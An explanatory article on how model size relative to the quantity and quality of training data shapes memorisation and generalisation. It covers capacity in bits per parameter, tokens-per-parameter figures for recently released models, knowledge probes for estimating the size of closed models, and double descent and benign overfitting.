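# How model size relative to the amount and quality of training data shapes what neural networks learn

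## What is being compared when model size is set against training data?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training automatically adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. What the network learns depends on how much information those numbers can store and how much the examples contain. A network with plenty of storage can record each example individually. If the examples contain many times more information than the network can store, it cannot do this, and it can improve only by learning patterns that many examples share. The companies that build language models (the networks behind chatbots) decide how large a model to build and how much text to collect, clean and repeat in training. These choices affect what the model costs to run and whether it can reproduce private or copyrighted text.

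### Parameters, tokens and loss

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. Current language models have from a few hundred million to more than a trillion parameters. The training data is mostly text, which a program called a tokenizer cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) give an average of four to five characters per token for the models they examined.

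At every position in a text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these small adjustments turn a network with random parameters into one that can produce fluent prose.

The loss is the average error that remains. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024. These are the same bits used to measure computer storage, because a compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store the text in about as many bits as its total loss. The content of a dataset and the storage capacity of a network can therefore be measured in the same unit.

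A low loss on a particular passage can have two causes. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model may later produce that answer because the text was in its training data, or because it can do arithmetic. Memorisation is the information a network holds about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern of the data would tell it. Generalisation is correct prediction on examples outside the training data, through patterns that examples share. To separate them, Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model, which stands for the general pattern, and ask how much the trained model improves on it for a given passage x:

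memorised bits = −log₂ p_reference(x) + log₂ max(p_reference(x), p_trained(x))

Suppose the reference model needs 160 bits to encode a 64-token passage and the trained model needs 40. The trained model then holds 120 bits about that passage. If the trained model needs at least as many bits as the reference, the formula gives zero, even if the model can continue the passage fluently. The result depends on the reference model, because a weak one makes ordinary skill at predicting text look like memorisation.

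As a model processes a token, each of its layers represents that token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every token. The length of the list is the network's width. Beam, a language model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has a width of 5,120, so each list is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A property of the text usually corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, there might be a direction for "this text is in French". To check for this property, one multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the products. A large sum indicates that the text is in French. A property that a network represents in this way is called a feature.

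### Three versions of the ratio

The usual measure of the balance between model size and training data is tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters. It is popular because it is easy to compute from two published figures and because a well-known rule of thumb uses it. *Arkios* (2026), a report on a small English-Nepali model, cites this rule as roughly 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of a fixed computing budget.

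The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer, though. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers in the paper's comparison. Token counts can also include repeated data. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were unique because it used some sources more than once.

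An older practice, from statistics and image recognition, is to count training examples per parameter. This works well when it is clear what counts as one example. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that the curve has captured anything real. With text, it is unclear what an example would be. Morris and colleagues cut their text into sequences of 64 tokens, while Reflection AI packed Beam's into sequences of 16,384, so the same corpus would contain 256 times as many examples under the first convention. A deeper problem is that classical learning theory assumes examples are drawn independently from a single source, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Black Box* that web text does not meet that assumption. Copies of the same news story, for instance, are not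 independent examples.

The remaining version compares information with capacity, both in bits:

ratio = (tokens × bits per token) ÷ (parameters × bits of capacity per parameter)

Capacity here means the most information that a trained network can be shown to hold about its data. This version is harder to compute because it requires estimates of both bit figures, but it distinguishes datasets that give a model the same number of tokens per parameter. For example, a million tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carry 11 million bits, since log₂ 2,048 is 11. A million tokens of ordinary English carry perhaps 2.5 million bits, and one sentence repeated to fill a million tokens carries almost nothing after the first copy.

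The bit version also explains why image classifiers and language models often seem to follow different rules. A network that sorts a million photographs into 1,000 kinds needs at most about 10 bits per photograph to get every label right, or 10 million bits in total, however many pixels the photographs have. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in small language models, three million parameters would be enough. A network is overparameterised when it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example exactly, and image classifiers reach that state easily. A language model has to predict every token of its data, which takes far more capacity.

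### What lowers the quality of data

Data quality is how much learnable information each token carries. Four things lower it, and Reflection AI's account of preparing Beam's data has examples of most of them.

*Errors* are wrong or corrupt text in the corpus. When Reflection AI used an image-reading model to transcribe PDF documents, the model sometimes responded to blank or unclear pages by repeating a line or counting upwards indefinitely. This output looked like part of a document but corresponded to nothing on the page.

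*Repetition* adds tokens without adding much information. The company's web text, excluding pages in other languages, came to 111 trillion tokens after it removed exact copies and 52.7 trillion after it also removed near-duplicates.

*Narrow coverage* means the data, however clean, misses much of what the model is supposed to handle. The Arkios team could find only about 4.18 billion unique tokens of public Nepali text and had to repeat them. The team expects a larger model trained on the same Nepali text to improve much more in English than in Nepali.

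A model may learn little from *irrelevant text*, even when the text is accurate and unique. Reflection AI gives the examples of book indexes and bare lists of references, which its software transcribed correctly and then discarded.

The main risk in using the bit ratio is that these defects affect it in different directions. Repetition lowers the information per token, as it should, but errors raise it, because a random misspelling is hard to predict and so takes many bits to encode. By a naive count, the noisiest corpus contains the most information. The random sequences above carry more than four times as many bits per token as English but contain no pattern. So the information in a dataset has to be split into a part that follows from learnable patterns and a part that a network could only store item by item. Nobody can make that split exactly for real text, but the bit ratio can at least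 account for it, unlike tokens per parameter.

Relevance also depends on what the model is for. Reflection AI tested a standard set of web filters on the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had kept, and found that they would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in each group. Its own filters were also strict, cutting its web text from 52.7 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion. "Quality" in a developer's report therefore reflects that developer's judgement, and two corpora of the same size and reputation may differ considerably in content.

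### A worked example

Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Getting from there to the bit ratio requires converting the tokens and the parameters to bits separately.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The file that stores its parameters at full precision takes up roughly 32 gigabytes.

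This estimate assumes that the text holds 2.5 bits per token. Scheibner and colleagues give some support for that figure. They used several language models to estimate how unpredictable English web text remains for a reader with thousands of characters of context, and found roughly half a bit per character, or 2 to 2.5 bits per token at four to five characters per token. The figure is higher with less context, and for less predictable text such as poetry. At 2.5 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens hold about 37 trillion bits, roughly 1,300 times what the model can store. If the assumption were off by a factor of two, the ratio would be 650 or 2,600, and the text would still hold far more than the model can store.

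(Morris and colleagues give the size of this corpus as around 7 terabytes on disk. That would be less than half a byte per token. Plain English text at four to five characters per token would take 60 to 75 terabytes, so it is safer to start from the token count.)

A model in this position is far from overparameterised for its corpus as a whole. It could store at most about 11.5 billion tokens word for word, under a tenth of one per cent of the total, and only if it stored nothing else. But it has ample capacity for small parts of the corpus. A novel of 100,000 words is some 125,000 tokens, or about 310,000 bits, and the model could hold around 90,000 such novels. The overall ratio of 1,300 to 1 means that the model cannot store everything exactly, but it does not prevent the model from storing a particular book, a licence text or a list of telephone numbers exactly, or determine which parts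 are stored.

### Released models

"The number of parameters" is ambiguous for many recent models. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters are in separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. Most of Beam's layers have 256 experts, 8 of which process any one token, so the model has 501.3 billion parameters in total but only 23.4 billion are active for each token. A model without this division is called dense and uses all its parameters on every token.

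The figures below come from the developers' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* (March 2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers two models, and the *Beam* report. They cover only pre-training, the long first phase on general text, and not later stages such as trial-and-error training on tasks. The ratios are rounded.

| Model | Parameters, total | Parameters, active | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
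|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
| Beam | 501.3 billion | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 47 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 110 | 2,500 |
| LFM2.5-350M (dense) | 350 million | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 80,000 |

For the mixture-of-experts models, counting active rather than total parameters raises the ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of 20 to 30. Kimi K2 falls below the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter on its total count and far above it on its active count. Which count is right depends on the question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common view that the amount of computation depends on the active parameters while stored knowledge depends on the total, since every expert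 keeps its parameters whether or not a given token uses them. The total is therefore the better denominator for comparing data with storage, though this is a reasonable inference more than a measurement, because Morris and colleagues obtained their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from dense models.

At 2.5 bits per token and 3.6 bits per parameter, the bit ratio is about 0.7 times the number of tokens per parameter. Counting total parameters, Kimi K2's training text contains about 11 times as much information as the model could store, and LFM2.5-350M's about 56,000 times. For Beam the figure is 33, or 19 counting only unique tokens. All five models have more training data than they could store, but the largest would need only 10 or 20 times their capacity to hold all of it, compared with 1,300 times for the 8-billion-parameter example.

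For many other models, no one outside the company can do this calculation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives each model's parameter count by component, but its section on pre-training describes the data as large and diverse without giving the number of tokens.

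## How much information can one parameter hold?

Comparing a dataset with a network in bits requires knowing how many bits each parameter can hold. Researchers measure this by training networks on invented data, whose information content they know exactly, and counting how many bits of it the trained networks hold. Published figures range from under 1 to about 4 bits per parameter.

### Random strings

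The figure of 3.6 bits comes from networks that Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens. They picked every token from a vocabulary of 2,048 with equal probability, whatever the tokens before it. Such strings contain no pattern, so a network that does better on its training strings than a probability of 1 in 2,048 per token must have memorised something about them. For N strings of S tokens each, over a vocabulary of V tokens:

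stored bits = N × S × log₂ V − code length of the data under the trained network

The first term is the entropy of the data, which is the number of bits needed to write down the strings without using the network. The code length is the network's total loss on those strings. The reference model is uniform guessing, which exactly matches the distribution of the random strings. Capacity is the largest number of bits the network stores across all dataset sizes.

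The networks were small transformers, the design used in almost all current language models. A transformer's two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

A 64-token string carries 704 bits, at 11 bits per token. A network with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, enough for about 35,700 strings. Given 10,000 strings, such a network can learn them all. Given 100,000, which carry 70.4 million bits, it should still hold only about 25 million bits, or some 250 per string. Morris and colleagues estimated capacity from this plateau, where adding more strings no longer increases the total stored. When they measured how much an overfull network compressed each random string, the values clustered around one average, so the network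 had a partial record of nearly all the strings rather than a full record of a third of them.

Individual networks held between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter, and a line fitted to the results has a slope of 3.64. Morris and colleagues then used that slope to predict how much a network would store if the number of strings stayed at 4,096 but their length changed. With 32 tokens per string, a network of about 660,000 parameters stored essentially all 1.44 million bits. With 256 tokens per string, the strings carried 11.5 million bits and the network stored 2.44 million, compared with the predicted 2.45 million. The average error over all lengths was 1.7 per cent.

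Reaching the plateau takes a lot of training. In every run, the network trained on about 2 billion strings, counting repeats, so each string in a set of 35,700 appeared about 57,000 times. Each string in a set of 8 million appeared only about 250 times, and in a test of convergence, the amount the network stored had by then reached little more than half the plateau. Morris and colleagues expected that amount to keep rising with more training.

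### Facts about invented people

A network that holds 250 of a string's 704 bits could not recite the string. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured something closer to knowledge. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and workplace, and wrote these details up as short English biographies. The values came from fixed lists, such as 300 universities and 263 employers, that allow about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so one person's details carry 47.6 bits. With a million people and 160 million possible names, each name adds another 7.3 bits.

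Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a network had learned by comparing its total loss on the words that carry these facts with the number of bits the facts contain. Predicting the stock phrases around those words did not count. In networks from 1 million to 500 million parameters, capacity peaked at 2 bits per parameter or slightly more, and no network exceeded 2.3. When the facts came to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the network learned nearly all of them. A million biographies hold about 55 million bits, so by this rule a network of 31 million parameters is large enough.

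These results required 1,000 exposures of each fact, where an exposure is one appearance in training, in any wording. A single pass through a large corpus can therefore include thousands of exposures of a well-known fact. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Every fact in these runs appeared equally often, and the text contained little else. Adding worthless text lowered capacity for the useful facts much further.

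Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the networks could use what they had stored. They taught each network to answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" for half of the people, then asked about the other half. The networks could retrieve most of what they had stored, and only those filled to capacity lost noticeable accuracy, by a factor of 1.2. Retrieval depended on training with biographies that were worded in varied ways. When each person had one fixed biography, repeated 1,000 times, networks still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. But earlier work by the same pair had found that networks trained this way could answer almost no questions about such people, so a count of stored bits can greatly overstate usable knowledge.

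Allen-Zhu and Li use the figure of 2 bits per parameter to predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This prediction extrapolates to a model 14 times larger than any they trained. The comparison is also weak, because they counted the words in those sources (about 20 billion) and only assumed that the words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Each fact would also need to appear about 1,000 times during training.

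### Numerical precision and experts

A parameter takes up a fixed number of bits in memory, commonly 16 or 32 during training, but most of those bits store nothing about the data. When Morris and colleagues doubled the memory per parameter from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only 9 per cent, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Developers often round the parameters of a finished model to 8 or 4 bits to make it cheaper to run, a step called quantisation. Rounding to 8 bits barely reduced the capacity of Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, even those that were full. An 8-bit parameter can therefore hold about 2 bits of retrievable facts, a quarter of its physical storage. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, applied after training, and suggest that training with the rounding already in place might preserve more.

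Morris and colleagues mention that other researchers have compressed models to below 2 bits per parameter while keeping much of their usefulness. A model compressed this far cannot hold 2 bits of facts per parameter, let alone 3.6. Much of a model's usefulness must therefore require less than its full capacity.

Mixture-of-experts models appear to store facts even in parameters that sit idle for most tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li built networks with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters on any one token. Capacity per total parameter dropped by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100, far less than the roughly elevenfold drop expected if idle parameters stored nothing. This is direct evidence for using total parameters when comparing data with storage, though at a lower rate of roughly 1.5 bits each. At that rate, Kimi K2's training text would contain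 about 25 times as much information as the model could store, compared with 11 times at 3.6 bits. Kimi K2 is also sparser than any model in the experiment, with about 3 per cent of its parameters active.

### Why the estimates differ

Song and Ye (2026) report a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. Their transformers had to learn one random label for each input of four random tokens. There were 115 possible labels, so each label carried 6.85 bits of information.

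| What the network had to store | Parameters | Appearances of each item in training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 64-token strings | about 0.1 to 20 million | tens of thousands, if the data just fill the network | about 3.6 |
| Facts in invented biographies | 1 to 500 million | 1,000 | 2 |
| Facts in invented biographies | 1 to 500 million | 100 | 1 |
| One random label per input | about 5,600 to 20,700 | up to 5,000 | 0.785 |

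Part of the difference comes from what is counted as stored information. With the random strings, every token counts towards the total. In Song and Ye's task, the network has to tell thousands of inputs apart before it can label them, but the information it stores about the inputs isn't counted.

Their training method also made memorisation harder. They used dropout, which switches off a random share of activations at each step, and strong weight decay, which continually shrinks every parameter towards zero. Allen-Zhu and Li turned dropout off, and for the 1,000-exposure runs they set weight decay at least 50 times lower. The 0.785 figure therefore describes a very small network trained in a way that hinders memorisation, and it would be a mistake to apply it to language models generally.

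The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits is harder to explain. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would help, but they did not try it, and Morris and colleagues' networks saw their strings far more often. The two studies also used different types of data, so we can't tell from either study how much of the gap comes from training time. Allen-Zhu and Li's way of counting parameters probably narrows the gap. They left out the parameters for vocabulary entries that never occurred in their data, which cuts the smallest GPT-2 model from 124 million parameters to 88 million and raises their bits-per-parameter figures.

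The architectures tested differed mainly in how quickly they learned facts. With 1,000 exposures, the designs used in Meta's Llama and in Mistral's models stored about 2 bits per parameter, the same as GPT-2, and so did a version of GPT-2 with no feed-forward layers. With 100 exposures, the Llama and Mistral designs stored less than GPT-2 by a factor of 1.3, which Allen-Zhu and Li traced to a type of feed-forward layer that is harder to train. Removing GPT-2's feed-forward layers reduced its capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

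All of these figures are lower bounds. Each is an amount that a trained network was shown to hold, and training may miss parameter values that would hold more. A plateau shows that extra data no longer increases the amount stored under one training procedure, but a better procedure might raise the plateau. The figures of 0.785 and 3.6 therefore do not contradict each other.

For a real language model, 3.6 bits per parameter is best read as the raw storage possible under favourable conditions, while 2 bits is a better guide to storage of well-repeated facts. With either figure, the 15 trillion training tokens of the 8-billion-parameter model far exceed its capacity: the ratio of data to capacity is about 1,300 at 3.6 bits and about 2,300 at 2 bits.

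### What can be proved

A parameter stored in b bits can hold at most b bits of information. A network with P such parameters has at most 2^(Pb) possible states. N yes-or-no labels can be assigned in 2^N ways, and a network that can memorise any assignment needs a different state for each, so N can be at most Pb. The true capacity of a 16-bit parameter is therefore between the measured 3.5 bits and 16 bits.

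Some theorems allow a parameter to hold far more information, but only if it is stored at high precision. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can memorise one label for each of N sequences with only about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no transformer can manage with substantially fewer. A million labels would then need on the order of a thousand parameters. But each parameter also needs about √N bits of precision, here around a thousand, so the total is still about N bits. Networks in practice have a fixed 8, 16 or 32 bits per parameter, so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the information, as it does in the experiments.

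Kajitsuka and Sato compare their result with earlier ones, which depend heavily on what the proof assumes:

- For transformers with a single layer, Madden and colleagues (2024) proved that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N times the size of the vocabulary, even if each parameter has unlimited precision. The √N result depends on a deep network.
- If the network has to label all n tokens of each sequence, and not just the last, the requirement rises to about √(nN). Kajitsuka and Sato prove that this is necessary only for a simplified form of attention.
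- The √N result also assumes that different tokens have clearly different input vectors. Without such an assumption, Sontag (1997) showed that memorising N arbitrary points can take at least (N − 1)/2 parameters.

These proofs establish that suitable parameter values exist. They do not show that training would find them, so they cannot replace the measurements.

### Estimating the size of closed models

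Developers of closed models often keep their parameter counts secret. If facts take up storage at a known rate, the number of facts a model can recall should give a lower bound on its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tries to estimate model size this way. (Yuanzhi Li, of the biography experiments, is a different researcher.) The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, of which 1,311 passed a check for ambiguity. They ask for facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a minor museum opened or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist.

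Li gave the questions to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, and the line accounts for 91 per cent of their variance. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points. Li uses the line to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

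The estimate depends little on the capacity figures. Li puts the information in a founding year at about 9 bits, so 1,311 such answers come to about 12,000 bits, which 6,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. A high score is informative only because the questions are a sample from a much larger set of equally obscure facts, and nobody has counted those facts. The estimate therefore rests on the fitted line and on the assumption that closed models resemble the open ones.

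Two of Li's findings do suggest that the test measures storage. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67 per cent of the variance in scores and active parameters only 41 per cent, which agrees with the biography experiments. Li also detected no improvement on the test in newer models over older ones of the same size, whereas scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, rose by about 2 points a month at constant size.

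The method is much weaker at estimating the size of an individual model. When Li left each open model out of the fit and predicted its size from the others, 72 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of two. But the prediction was 18 billion parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion.

A better test is to change the score without changing the parameters. Many models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer. Switching it on changed the average score by only 2.3 points, but it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 17.3. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that makes the model look 12 times larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, which makes it look five times smaller.

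Refusals have a similar effect, because "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Without thinking mode, the estimate is about 1.3 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

The estimates also depend on the scoring rule. An earlier version of the study, which put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, subtracted marks for wrong answers. Li credits Sturb and LawrenceC's *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) with finding that the scoring did not match its description and that the largest estimates depended heavily on the penalty. In a reply posted as bojieli, Li recalculated GPT-5.5's size under several rules. With one fixed penalty and a fit to mixture-of-experts models only, the estimate was 7.8 trillion if negative scores at any level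 of obscurity counted as zero, and 2.6 trillion if they did not. Li conceded that the study should have given a range. The revised version gives one and drops the penalty, but its estimates above a trillion parameters still depend on only two open models of that size.

Li now recommends the method for estimating orders of magnitude and for ranking models. Such estimates are reasonable for models that seldom refuse. The rankings are doubtful because switching modes can change one model's estimate by a factor of 12, and the estimates for most of the leading closed models differ by much less.

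## Why can a network with capacity to spare fit noisy data and still generalise?

A network whose capacity far exceeds the information in its training labels can store every label, including the wrong ones. Classical statistics predicts that a model this flexible will perform badly on new examples, yet large neural networks often perform well. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how striking this discrepancy is by changing only the labels.

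Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes and another 10,000 for testing. One network, with about 1.65 million parameters, labelled every training picture correctly and got 86 per cent of the test pictures right. They then gave every training picture a random label and trained the same network again with the same settings. It again matched every training label, but it got only 9.8 per cent of the test pictures right, no better than guessing.

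Storing the random labels takes little of the network's capacity. Each label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so all 50,000 come to about 166,000 bits, or about a tenth of a bit per parameter. The surprising result is the 86 per cent. The usual explanation for good generalisation, that a model can represent only fairly simple functions, does not apply here. Such a model would fail to fit random labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, and this network fitted them perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the architecture alone cannot explain generalisation. An explanation also has to involve something like the size of the trained parameters, how compressible the network is, or the structure of the data.

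Deliberate measures against overfitting are not enough to explain why the network generalises. Weight decay and randomly cropping the images raised the test score only from 86 to 89 per cent. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95 per cent of random labels without such measures and about 90 per cent with them.

### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error falls and then rises as a model grows, because very small models miss real patterns and large ones fit chance patterns in the training set. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, tested much larger models and found that the error falls a second time. They named this curve double descent.

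One of their experiments trained random-feature models on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so training sets only the last layer. Test error peaked when the model had 10,000 random features, one for each training digit, and at that size it was useless as a classifier. With more features the error fell again, eventually below its lowest value before the peak.

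The peak is at the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training example exactly. At that size there is essentially only one way to fit the data, even if the resulting function varies wildly between the examples. A larger model can fit the same data in infinitely many ways, and Belkin and colleagues chose the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients). Adding features makes a smaller norm possible. When they fitted a curve through ten points, 40 features gave a norm of about 695, while 4,000 features gave about 159 and a visibly smoother curve.

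In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same shape in modern networks. They varied the width of a standard image classifier, ResNet18, and mislabelled a chosen share of the training images. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, test error levelled off near the threshold and then started falling again. With wrong labels added, test error rose to a peak there instead, and the peak grew as the share of wrong labels increased. The peak also moved towards larger networks, because labels that follow no pattern take more capacity to fit.

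Without added noise, the peak is often absent. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test error most often fell steadily as networks grew, and that double descent appeared when the training labels were noisy. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports the same contrast in two-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits. But Nakkiran and colleagues found peaks without added noise, including on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Their summary of the work, *Deep Double Descent* (Windows on Theory, 2019), describes these peaks as much smaller and easy to miss.

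Whether a network is near its peak in test error depends on training time and the amount of data as well as model size. Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error. They expect the peak to occur when that number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a large network can pass through the peak during a single run. More data can move a network with capacity to spare towards the peak. In a translation experiment, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. Stopping training at the best moment usually removes the peak, because the network never fits the training set exactly.

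### An exact formula for linear regression

Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose each of n examples has p independent features of equal variance, and the value to predict is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Let g = p/n be the number of parameters per example, s the variance of the noise, and r the signal strength, which is the sum of the squared true weights. The model takes the best fit or, when many fits are equally good, the one with the smallest norm. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove that for large n and p the excess error, which is the average squared distance from the noise-free value, approaches:

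for g below 1: s·g/(1 − g)

for g above 1: r(1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1)

With r = 1, a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The fitted models have these errors:

| Parameters per example, g | Error with noise, s = 0.25 | Error without noise, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

With noise, the error grows without limit as g approaches 1 from either side. This peak comes entirely from the noise, because the error is otherwise zero up to g = 1 and then rises smoothly.

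The term r(1 − 1/g) is the signal that the model misses. With more features than examples, the n examples determine the weights along only n of p directions, and the smallest-norm solution sets their components in the other directions to zero. The term s/(g − 1) is the error from fitting noise. It shrinks as g grows because the model can spread the noise over more features, with a smaller weight on each.

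Even correctly labelled data can contain "noise" in this sense. If a model leaves out features that matter, and these are independent of the ones it has, it cannot predict their effect, which then behaves exactly like noise. This helps to explain the peaks on correctly labelled pictures. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise regard label noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the model can represent.

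The formula predicts no advantage for large models. Above the threshold the lowest error is 0.75, at g = 2, which is three times the error at g = 0.5. Hastie and colleagues get a different result when the features are many imperfect readings of a few underlying variables. Each new feature then adds information about those variables, and above the threshold the error keeps falling as the model grows, as it often does in neural networks. Spreading out the noise is therefore not enough on its own, and extra parameters help when they also capture more of the structure in the data.

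Linear regression is connected to neural networks in two ways. Gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, reaches the smallest-norm solution of a linear regression if all the weights start at zero. Some very wide networks change so little in training that a linear model describes them well. But Hastie and colleagues caution that most networks learn their features as they train, which could change the result considerably.

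### How much harm fitted noise does

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a linear model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. Suppose the inputs vary strongly in a few directions, which carry the signal, and only slightly in a great many others. The model can fit the noise using small weights on the weak directions. A new example has small values in those directions, unrelated to those of the training examples, so the fitted noise barely affects the prediction.

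Leaving out constant factors, the cost of the noise is:

s × (k/n + n/R)

Here k is the number of strong directions and R is the effective number of weak ones, which equals their actual number if they all vary equally. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, fitting the noise adds an error of 0.01 + 0.01, or 2 per cent of the noise variance. With 5,000 weak directions, it adds 21 per cent. Fitting noise is therefore harmless only when there are many more weak directions than examples. The total variance in all directions must also be small compared with the number of examples, n, or the model distorts the signal.

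Real networks seem to do worse than this. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens as they receive more and more data with a constant rate of noise:

- *Benign*: the error approaches the lowest possible value. Bartlett and colleagues' favourable cases are of this kind.
- *Tempered*: the error settles above the lowest possible value. Joining noisy points with straight lines has this effect, and so does copying the label of the single most similar training example.
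- *Catastrophic*: the error grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the level of guessing. An example is a polynomial that passes exactly through every noisy point.

For kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs, the outcome depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. If the variance in the i-th direction is i^(−α), with α above 1, the excess error settles at (α − 1)s, which is 0.125 when α = 1.5 and s = 0.25. If the variance falls much faster, the fit is catastrophic, while a penalty on large weights makes the fit benign. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but it closely matched the paper's experiments.

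Mallinar and colleagues then trained image classifiers until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The damage was tempered, with each percentage point of wrong training labels adding roughly one percentage point of error on correctly labelled test pictures. More data did not remove this error. But when they stopped training early, networks that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 in photographs approached zero test error despite considerable noise. They tested only moderately sized datasets, so very large networks might behave differently.

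Noise can therefore lower a network's test accuracy even when the network fits its training data perfectly and still scores well. The test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' networks also fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

### Why training tends to find simple solutions

Early stopping works because networks usually learn the general pattern before they learn the noise. Mallinar and colleagues showed this with a task where the correct answer was always 1 and the training labels were 1 plus random noise. The network came close to the best possible test error early in training. It then began to fit the noise, and its test error rose while its training error kept falling.

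*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, Infinite Faculty's overview of this research, attributes this to networks learning shared patterns faster than arbitrary labels. Thousands of examples that share a pattern all push the parameters in the same direction, whereas only one example pushes the network to learn each arbitrary label. By the time the network starts to learn the arbitrary labels, it already predicts most of the other labels correctly.

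Networks may also generalise because their design favours simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random parameter settings are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. If training picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data, it will usually find a simple function.

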